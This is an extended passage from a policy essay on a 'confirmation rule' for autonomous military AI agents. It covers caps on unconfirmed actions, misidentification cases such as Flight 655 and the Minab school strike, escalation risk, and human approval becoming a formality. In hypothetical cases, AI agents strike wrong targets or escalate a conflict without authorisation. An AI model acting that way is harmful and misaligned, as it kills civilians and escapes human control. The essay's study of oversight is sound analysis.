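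Responsibility also doesn't depend on a person choosing each target. RUSI argues that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes that harm civilians even if nobody explicitly decided to strike. The ICRC takes a similar view of the law. If an agent bombs the wrong bunker, a court could still try the commander who let it choose bunkers without adequate safeguards.

Investigators sometimes struggle to establish who or what made a decision. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. After the Minab school strike, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children, Democratic lawmakers asked the defence secretary whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human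 had verified it, in questions published by Common Dreams. An investigator cannot question the right officer if the records don't show who chose the target or checked it.

An agent could in some ways leave better evidence than an officer. Its software can store every image it received and every command it sent, and engineers can rerun the same model on the same inputs. Either an agent or an officer may give a false explanation of its choice. The argument about responsibility therefore mostly supports requiring good records and a named commander, and a military could require both for agents too.

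### Judgement before the strike

An officer might still choose strikes better than an AI agent, even if neither can confirm the effects afterwards. Masterson gives an example from 1991 of what an experienced commander can contribute. An American ground commander saw a stronger Iraqi force massing to attack and asked for air support. The only aircraft that could arrive in time were B-52 bombers with unsuitable bombs. Later pictures showed craters across the desert but no destroyed vehicles, and the damage was assessed as "no apparent damage". But the Iraqi force had retreated, and the commander called the mission a success. He knew that the aim was to stop an attack, and that frightening the enemy could achieve this as well as destroying its tanks.

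Schwarzkopf's decision to begin the ground offensive also looks sound in hindsight. Even his own command's estimates were below his 50% goal for all three kinds of equipment, but the postwar figure for tanks was 48%.

Two good decisions by experienced officers can't show that people generally judge better than agents. People have also had the least chance to improve their judgement on the excluded actions. An officer may have approved cyberattacks for ten years without learning which of them worked. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition include practice with rapid and clear feedback, which these actions don't provide.

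People also judge from limited information. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI in selecting targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. An agent that has read every report on a site might notice something a tired officer with three pages of notes might miss, such as a military building that has become a school, though the agent could also misread the reports.

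A military could test this by giving officers and AI agents old cases in which investigators eventually established the truth, hiding the outcomes and comparing their choices. But the tests would have to resemble real operations. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how the models behave in hierarchical settings under time pressure, or about how people work with them under stress. People may rely on the model too much, fix on its first suggestion or gradually lose their own skill.

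Even if officers turned out to judge better, that would not justify dividing decisions by whether their effects can be confirmed. An officer's better judgement would be just as valuable in choosing a truck on an open road, where the rule lets the agent act alone, as in choosing a bunker. It would be a reason to give people the decisions they make best, whether or not the results can be confirmed.

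### When approval becomes a formality

All of these replies assume that the officer really makes the decision. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI is identifying more of the targets and leaving people less time to intervene. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the coverage, describes the issue as whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority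 to make a meaningful choice.

Several of the witnesses came from organisations that campaign for limits on military AI, but the Pentagon also describes a large increase in speed. Stanley (2026) told Congress in written testimony that AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region. The two sides disagree about whether people can still exercise judgement at that speed.

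How much time officers have to check each target depends partly on staffing. RUSI cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. If one officer had approved 1,000 targets without a break, each would have received about 86 seconds. If 20 officers had been on duty throughout, each target could have had nearly half an hour. RUSI notes that the degree of human oversight is unclear, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war, when they had more time.

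Time is of little use if the officer has only the system's output to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems' recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. An officer who sees only the system's map, confidence score and summary can check that they agree with one another, but they will usually agree even when the underlying data are wrong.

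The earlier arithmetic shows how few errors human approval would prevent if it were only a formality. Suppose an agent recommends 500 strikes a day, 1% of them wrong, and reports still take three days. With no officer, there are 15 undetected errors at any time. An officer who has time to investigate and rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations reduces this to six. An officer who hurries and rejects only 10% reduces it to 13.5. The hurried officer's approval satisfies the confirmation rule but removes very little of the danger. The advantage of human slowness is also lost, because the officer is now taking part in 500 actions a day.

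Members of the US Congress proposed a partial remedy in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that their bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. This would give the officer independent evidence to check before the strike. But the bill would also accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses, and Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that control is not just a question of who clicks last. A minimum decision time would address the haste more directly, though an officer could let the time pass without checking the target.

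### A limit on pace for officers and agents

The objection shows that poor confirmation is not, by itself, a reason to prefer human decisions. There is still a case for limiting the speed and scale of actions that nobody can check, because undetected errors increase with the number of actions, whoever acts. The limit should therefore apply to officers too, especially when they are approving an agent's recommendations.

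One simple version would extend the cap on agents' unconfirmed actions to every unit, whether people or agents make the decisions. With a cap of 15 unconfirmed actions at a time, a unit could take five actions a day if reports take three days, but only one every six days if they take 90. A military would probably set a higher cap for jamming than for bombing. It would also have to count the actions of all units that use the same model or database toward a single cap, since those units may share a fault. Otherwise, a hundred units with a cap of 15 each could have 1,500 unconfirmed strikes at once, all of them mistaken.

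For some actions, a clear report never arrives. The cap then limits the total number of such actions, so after 15 neither the agent nor the officer could take another until somebody found out what effect at least one had had. Commanders would object to this in a long war and might persuade their superiors to raise the cap, but they would still have to state how many actions they were prepared to take without knowing the results.

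## The objection that a confirmable action can still be catastrophic

A cap on unconfirmed actions counts a jammed radio and a bombed apartment block as one action each. The confirmation rule ignores the same difference. The harm that an agent does by mistake is

total harm = number of wrong actions × average harm of each,

and confirmation can reduce only the number. In the earlier example with a ten-second reporting delay, the agent took about 1.3 wrong actions before it halted. If each of them wastes a missile on an empty field, the harm is trivial. If each kills 100 people, the expected toll is about 130, and a perfect, instant sensor would lower it only to 100.

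The extreme case is an agent that fires a nuclear weapon at a city. It would easily pass the rule's test, because few events are easier to confirm than a nuclear explosion. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect this pattern. Seismometers and low-frequency sound detectors belong to separate networks and measure different things, so a single fault is unlikely to corrupt all the readings. These sensors already exist, so using them to confirm one more explosion would cost almost nothing.

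Confirmation reduces the number of wrong actions only if the sensor can detect the error. A camera that checks whether a target is burning will record a burning airliner as a success. For that kind of mistake, s in the error formula is zero. A report of "target destroyed" can be true even if the agent destroyed the wrong object, destroyed the intended object because of false information, or provoked the enemy into starting a larger war by destroying the right object.

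### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them and picking up speed. The plane did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

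The radar picture was excellent evidence of a kill, because the crew could see almost at once that the missiles had hit. But the Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down an F-14, and took several hours to acknowledge that the aircraft was an airliner.

Better evidence of the aircraft's identity was available before the launch. The US Navy's investigators found from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and broadcasting a civilian transponder code. The operator who reported a military code had probably picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still set to the airport's distance. A simple program comparing the crew's spoken reports with the recorded track could have raised the alarm.

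Soon afterwards, according to a 1992 *Newsweek* report, sailors on a nearby frigate, the *Montgomery*, saw a large wing fall into the sea with an engine pod still attached. An F-14's engines aren't mounted under its wings, so this sighting alone should have cast doubt on the identification.

### Stopping the second wrong shot

Quickly identifying a destroyed airliner can't save the people on it, but it may save the next flight. Suppose an agent with a similar fault guards a route on which six airliners fly each hour. If its sensor confirms only that the target was destroyed, nothing will stop the agent. If the sensor recognises 90% of wrongly destroyed airliners and reports within a minute, the agent will shoot down an average of 1.2 before it is stopped. If identification takes two hours, the average rises to about 13, though in practice airlines would probably stop flying sooner. With 290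 people on each flight, the faster report saves about 3,450 lives, but even a perfect, instant sensor would not save the 290 people on the first flight.

Two accidents with the Patriot system in 2003 involved more automation and show how hard it is to prevent a second mistaken shot. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile based on how it was flying. British investigators found that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, that the battery had no data link to units that might have corrected the mistake, and that its crew had about a minute to decide.

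On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said its operators had learned to trust the software.

The allies learned of the first mistake quickly, ten days before the second. An automatic halt across all the batteries would have saved the F/A-18 but left troops in Kuwait exposed to the ballistic missiles Iraq was still firing. Correcting the software's rule for anti-radar missiles might not have prevented the second error, which was of a different kind. A military that relies on confirmation to limit misidentification therefore has to decide beforehand how many of its weapons to halt after a single wrong shot.

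Several observers can also agree on the wrong target. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in one position. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and it wounded two Rangers. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy there, in which case the reports were less independent than they appeared. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision.

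### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The United States has not accepted responsibility. But the head of US Central Command told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried it out, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

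The attack's planners apparently meant to hit the school building but believed it was something else. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security notes that the Guards' navy used buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

The school building had once been part of the compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts that satellite images showed the walls and separate entrances that had cut it off over the years, as well as a playground and sports markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a website and other online evidence that anyone with a browser could have found.

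At least one American analyst did notice the change. In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site looked like a school, but had entered the remark in a tool with no connection to the main targeting database. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the database carried warnings that its intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

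The role of AI is harder to establish. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the error on human analysts. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought human error was more likely than a fault in new technology.

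AI has a larger role in later accounts. Chennamkulath summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, the outdated record and compressed timelines among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the Maven targeting platform had recommended the site. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently.

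These accounts are compatible. People left the record uncorrected for years, and a fast system may then have carried the error into a list of targets that nobody had time to examine properly. No published evidence suggests that an AI system launched the strike by itself. But an agent working from the same database could have made the same mistake, and the confirmation rule might have allowed the strike, because a building's destruction is visible from a drone overhead and a second camera can confirm it within a minute.

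### What happened after the strike

Confirmation could have done little to protect the school, because the missiles hit it at around the same time as the naval base. It might have protected later targets if somebody had quickly asked which other records were as old as the school's. Cohen reports that the military finished the first two phases of its battle damage assessment within a week, and that they indicated American responsibility. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, American forces would have struck some 2,400 targets while the assessors worked. Most of those targets were presumably sound, but the assessment came too late to stop strikes on any that weren't.

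The information then spread slowly. By early July, the Pentagon hadn't asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third phase of the assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry was meant to replace that phase. Cohen's other sources said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid further mistakes.

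Central Command eventually changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag signs of civilian use, but it still can't correct the military's main intelligence database.

The physical damage also did not show how many people had died. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, the senators cited reports of at least 175, and Amnesty counted 156. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The two independent counts, by Amnesty and the UN, nearly agree, but they took months.

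### Official counts of civilian deaths

Many deadly strikes attract much less attention than Minab, and official records often omit the civilians killed. In September 2015, the American-led coalition fighting the Islamic State posted a video of an air strike near Mosul, which it described as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The video accurately showed buildings blowing up, but they were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

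For *The Uncounted* (2017), which told Razzo's story, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of almost 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed survivors and local officials, examined the wreckage and compared their findings with the coalition's records. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures for Iraq implied one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that poor intelligence was often to blame.

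Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars concluded in 2019 that the coalition's four-month campaign to take Raqqa, Syria, in 2017 had killed more than 1,600 civilians. The coalition had by then acknowledged 159.

| Campaign | Official figure | Investigators' figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Iraq, share of strikes that killed civilians | 1 in 157 | 1 in 5 | About 31 |
| Raqqa, civilians killed | 159 | More than 1,600 | At least 10 |

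Neither comparison is exact. Khan and Gopal studied a few areas near Mosul, while the official rate covered all of Iraq. In Raqqa, investigators sometimes had to judge which side had killed someone, and they could not verify every death on the ground. Such errors might change the ratios a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold or thirtyfold gap.

If the official process recognises only one in 31 strikes that kill civilians, s for this kind of error is about 0.03 and 1/s is about 31. An agent that halted only after an official finding of civilian deaths would on average carry out about 31 such strikes, including the one that led to the finding, and more while the investigation ran.

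Better targeting software could reduce the number of these strikes, but it may not. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm rose after the US military introduced AI, but the increase may have had little to do with the technology, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

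### When a successful strike leads to escalation

An action can also hit the right target, kill no civilians and still end in disaster, because the enemy may respond by escalating. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Two Soviet generals there, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, feared its photographs would help the Americans plan an attack. They could not reach their commander, and they did not ask Moscow before ordering an air-defence battery to fire. Its missiles destroyed the plane and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

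The Soviet battery had shot down the U-2 it was aiming at, and the wreckage was on Cuban soil for anyone to inspect. Four days earlier, President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft should attack the missile site responsible. Now they had to work out whether the Kremlin had escalated deliberately. Kennedy chose to wait. If he had followed the earlier plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers on an island where, unknown to Washington, Soviet forces had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles.

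Two generals made this decision, but an AI agent in charge of the battery could have made it too. The agent destroys a legitimate target, the sensor confirms the loss, and the software clears the next shot. The enemy's leaders see only that they have lost an aircraft. They may assume that a government ordered the attack, when none did, and retaliate. They may also fear that their remaining weapons are about to be destroyed and use them while they can. If the agent treats the retaliating forces as new targets, the exchange continues.

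Quick confirmation does not restrain the agent here. Requiring it to confirm each action before taking the next makes matters worse in one respect, because an agent that succeeds every time is allowed to act again soonest. An agent that took 60 actions an hour could shoot down ten aircraft in ten minutes, with each kill properly confirmed, before a head of government had heard about the first.

The results of deliberate attacks can be just as hard to foresee. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours of starting the 2026 war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later, Iran was led by Khamenei's son and was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Governments chose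 this war, so it is not an example of accidental escalation, but sensor data from Tehran on the first day could not have shown how the war would go.

### What a sensor would have to observe

To cover these failures, a military would have to confirm much more than physical damage:

| Failure | Evidence before the action | Evidence afterwards | Likely delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hits the wrong object | Transponder codes, size, flight path, flight schedules | Shape and markings of the wreckage, reports of a missing aircraft | Minutes to hours |
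| The information is false, or civilians are inside | Recent images, public records, people coming and going | Bodies, hospital and burial records, interviews with survivors | Days to years |
| The enemy escalates | Intelligence about what its leaders would tolerate | Intercepted orders, movements of forces | Hours to months, sometimes never |

Identity is the most promising of these for a quick check. An aircraft has a recognisable shape and usually a transponder, and its owner will soon notice that it is missing. A person in a car is much harder to identify. On 29 August 2021, an American drone struck a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Central Command said the same day that large secondary explosions indicated explosives in the car. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later called the strike "righteous". It had killed ten civilians, including seven children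 and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

The video showed a second burst of fire, which the military initially took as proof that it had chosen the right car. Investigators later thought a propane tank in the courtyard was the more likely source. Reporters worked out what had happened by visiting the house and talking to Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

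Civilian harm is partly visible from the air. A drone that stays overhead may show people running from a building, ambulances, or neighbours digging, and any of these could be reason enough to halt an agent. But a collapsed roof hides the people beneath it, and a quiet street is weak evidence that nobody died. Collateral damage assessment could therefore require ground reports, though a force bombing enemy territory often has nobody there to make them. When no casualties are visible, the software should record civilian harm as "not determined".

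An agent can guard against the first two failures before it fires. At Minab, a search of public websites would have contradicted the database within seconds. A check before the action is therefore far more valuable than one after it wherever a single mistake can kill many people.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the confirmation rule can answer that it makes confirmability necessary for autonomy, but not sufficient, so it does not require giving an agent nuclear weapons just because satellites can detect the explosion. They can also point out that people authorised the attacks on the airliner, the school and the U-2, so requiring an officer's approval does not solve the problem either.

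The reply is correct, but the objection still holds for actions where a single error would do too much harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a fault of the kind that confirmation can catch, and that a military will accept an expected toll of no more than one death from such a fault. If each wrong strike destroys a truck with two people in it, the expected toll is about 0.03 deaths with a ten-second delay and about 29 with a 24-hour delay, which allows 1,441 wrong strikes, so the speed of confirmation determines whether this class of action is acceptable. If each wrong strike destroys an airliner with 290 people aboard, the expected toll is 2.9 deaths even with a perfect, instant sensor, and for a nuclear weapon that would kill 100,000 people, it is 1,000.

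In general, the expected toll is at least the chance of a fault multiplied by the harm of one wrong action. If that product exceeds what a military will accept, better sensors can't help, and a separate limit on harm has to exclude the action. The confirmation rule helps with the many smaller actions, where an unnoticed fault could repeat hundreds of times, but not with the cases that people fear most.

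A limit on harm also has a weakness, because someone has to estimate the harm in advance. The database listed the school as part of a naval base, so an estimate based on it would have predicted few civilian deaths. The limit would have to be based on the worst harm the weapon could plausibly do in that setting, such as killing as many people as could fit inside the building, regardless of how the target file describes them. That would exclude many lawful strikes on barracks and headquarters, and commanders would resent it.

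A limit on potential deaths also doesn't account for escalation. The missiles that hit the U-2 killed one pilot, fewer people than a strike on a fuel truck might, so such a limit would have allowed the launch. To forbid it, whoever wrote the permission would have had to consider who owned the aircraft and how the owner was likely to respond.

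## The objection that the rule gives the enemy the faster tempo

The confirmation rule slows decisions. An officer needs at least a few minutes to consider a strike that software could order in seconds, and an enemy that lets its AI agents decide could use those minutes to attack. A military that followed the rule might therefore lose even if it made fewer mistakes.

Tempo is how quickly a force acts compared with its enemy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that armed forces hope AI will speed up and improve the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A force that finishes the loop sooner can act before the situation changes. Suppose an enemy gun fires and drives off ten minutes later. A force that needs five minutes to plan its reply can hit the gun, but one that needs 19 will fire too late. Cutting the planning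 time from five minutes to five seconds gains nothing against this gun, but it would matter against a rocket launcher that leaves after two minutes.

### Calls for machine speed

US Army commanders expect a war in Europe to produce more targets than people can handle. After the multinational exercise Dynamic Front 26, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said the Army must be able to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, Army Times reported. It would also have to defeat 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones in the same period. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler called 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope" and said the answer was AI and automation.

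The 1,500 are targets, not strikes, and units might attack some of them several times and others never. Pickler was also talking about processing data, not deciding to fire. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the same newspaper that for now nobody was talking about delegating decisions to AI.

Hart (2025), a former British air vice-marshal, argues in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO should delegate authority to strike in advance, up to complete autonomy when conditions demand it. He recalls that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and expects a major war to require hundreds. Under his proposal, the degree of human control would vary with the situation. People would closely supervise strikes that might provoke a nuclear response, while targets such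 as enemy artillery would need a response faster than human decision-making allows. The confirmation rule would forbid an agent to strike a gun hidden under trees, however urgent the strike.

Hart's best argument is that an enemy will jam data links and attack headquarters, so units must be able to fight without them. A warship that loses contact still has a captain who can approve a strike, but a drone that loses its link has nobody aboard to approve one. Under the rule, its permission to attack would lapse, so an enemy could stop its attacks by jamming the link. The proposal is not NATO policy, and Hart now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing the plan requires.

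Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has made the most sweeping case for speed. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War 2026), he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he was mainly demanding faster adoption of AI, for example by deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon could do that without letting any model fire a weapon unsupervised. *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, criticizes the demand for faster adoption for measuring success by speed and not by reliability.

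Hegseth's attitude to testing is a more direct problem for the rule, because the rule depends on sensor trials. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing and evaluation now count as operational risks.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the lesson Hegseth drew from Ukraine was the value of adapting quickly, rather than of any one type of drone. The command would combine buying with operations, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs could keep revising their equipment together. The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo of 30 November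 that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching an initial capability by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation, though the two officials who issued the memo wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and adapt them quickly, and it does not mention removing people from decisions to strike.

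Quick adaptation also depends on confirmation. If engineers change a drone's software on Monday and the unit carries out 200 strikes by Friday, they need to know which strikes worked before they can tell whether the change helped. A unit that skips the checks may strike more targets that week, but it will learn very little from the strikes.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most detailed public figures on how much time AI could save come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams build planning tools in a couple of weeks and the Air Force compares them with military crews working by hand. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the first sprint produced a sevenfold speed-up with no more mistakes than people made. It also gave timings for the second, where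 the task was to match weapons to targets. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gave the results of the third, which covered more complicated plans involving aircraft, ships, satellites and cyberattacks.

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 (July 2025), time | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-2, usable plans | About the same accuracy as the AI | 70% for one tool |
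| DASH-3 (September 2025), time | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH-3, usable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The AI's errors in DASH-2 were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The errors may be easy to reduce. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

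Until then, checking uses up much of the time AI saves. The tools produced ten plans in 1/120 of the time the people took to produce three. If an officer then spent a minute checking each plan, the whole process would take just over ten minutes, which is only about 1.6 times faster than the people were.

DASH-3 is better evidence for the objection, because the best tool was more accurate as well as faster. If its results held in war, 1,500 AI plans a day would include 45 unusable ones, compared with 780 in the same number of human plans. But the comparison put the people at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and allowed an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company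 with the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing data beforehand, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Drafting a plan is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an order that units can carry out. If every step takes equally long, making this one 19 times faster shortens the whole process by about 7%. AI may speed up the other steps too, but the experiment didn't test them, and it didn't test the effects of carrying out the plans. Missiles fired under a tactically sound plan can still hit a school if a database lists it as a naval building.

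Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint but gives no speeds or error rates. It quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time".

### How much time approval takes

People made the final decision in the experiments and, officially, in the 2026 war against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Even so, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Pentagon briefing covered in New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*.

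The pace then dropped. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000 targets, or roughly 420 a day after the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) puts it at more than 11,000, or roughly 310 a day over the last 16 days. The pace more likely dropped because the forces had already hit the targets they had prepared before the war, or were short of weapons and aircraft, than because officers became three times slower at approving strikes.

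The confirmation rule leaves most of AI's speed intact, because an agent can still find targets and draft plans for the actions that the rule excludes. The delay comes from the time an officer takes to approve them, and it becomes more conspicuous as AI speeds up everything else. If planning takes 19 minutes and approval takes five, approval accounts for about a fifth of the total. If planning takes one minute, approval accounts for five-sixths, and a commander who wants to go faster will naturally look to shorten it.

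An army could assign enough officers to approve a steady flow of targets. If each approval took ten minutes, 1,500 a day would occupy 21 officers working 12-hour shifts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, with help from the Maven targeting platform, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed only 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But targets do not arrive steadily. If half of the 1,500 appeared within two hours, the army would need about 63 officers to approve them all in that time, and with fewer officers some targets would get away.

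### What waiting for reports costs

A cap on unconfirmed actions has a separate cost. The average number outstanding is the number of actions a day multiplied by the delay in days, so at 1,500 actions a day, a ten-minute delay leaves about ten outstanding and a 24-hour delay leaves 1,500. With a cap of ten, the cost in pace would be:

| Confirmation delay | Outstanding without a cap | Fastest pace with a cap of 10 | Pace lost |
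|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 | 86,400 a day | None |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 1,440 a day | 4% |
| 1 hour | 63 | 240 a day | 84% |
| 24 hours | 1,500 | 10 a day | 99% |

If confirmation takes ten minutes, raising the cap to 11 would remove the small loss of pace. If it takes 24 hours, a commander could keep the full pace only by raising the cap to 1,500, which means ordering a whole day's strikes without knowing what any of them did. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Air Force Times that a leader's picture of the situation can drift from reality within minutes.

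These are averages, and bursts are harder to handle. Suppose again that 750 targets appear within two hours. With a ten-minute delay, a cap of ten allows 60 strikes an hour, so the force could strike 120 targets in that time, leaving 630 waiting. A commander who expected such bursts would have to raise the cap to about 63 or use extra drones to shorten the delay.

### Where speed and confirmation conflict

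Missile defence is the most familiar case of a fight too fast for people. American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to fire automatically since the 1980s, once an operator switches that mode on. The rule would let an AI agent do the same job at close range, where the decision is urgent but a separate sensor can observe the result within seconds. Fast action is therefore largely compatible with confirmation in this case. If the Army shot down 1,200 missiles and drones a day and confirming each interception took ten seconds, an average of 0.14 interceptions would be awaiting confirmation at any moment.

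They conflict in jamming. Suppose a radar-guided missile needs 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, and the aircraft's AI jammer changes its signal twice a second as the missile's radar adapts. The crew can't observe what the radar is tracking, so the first clear evidence that the jamming has worked may be that the missile misses, after the jammer has taken 40 actions. A cap of ten actions would switch the jammer off after five seconds, and an officer could not sensibly approve any of the 40. The crew could fall back on an older jammer with a fixed list of responses, since the rule covers only AI systems, but the enemy may have designed the missile to defeat that list.

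In cyber defence, an intruder can spread through a network in minutes, while defenders may need weeks to establish that the intruder has gone. But here a commander can choose a smaller effect that can be confirmed quickly. If an agent disconnects an infected computer, a separate monitor can confirm within seconds that the computer is offline, and somebody can reconnect it if the agent was wrong. The rule would allow that action but exclude more ambitious ones, such as reopening the whole network on the grounds that the agent had removed the intruder.

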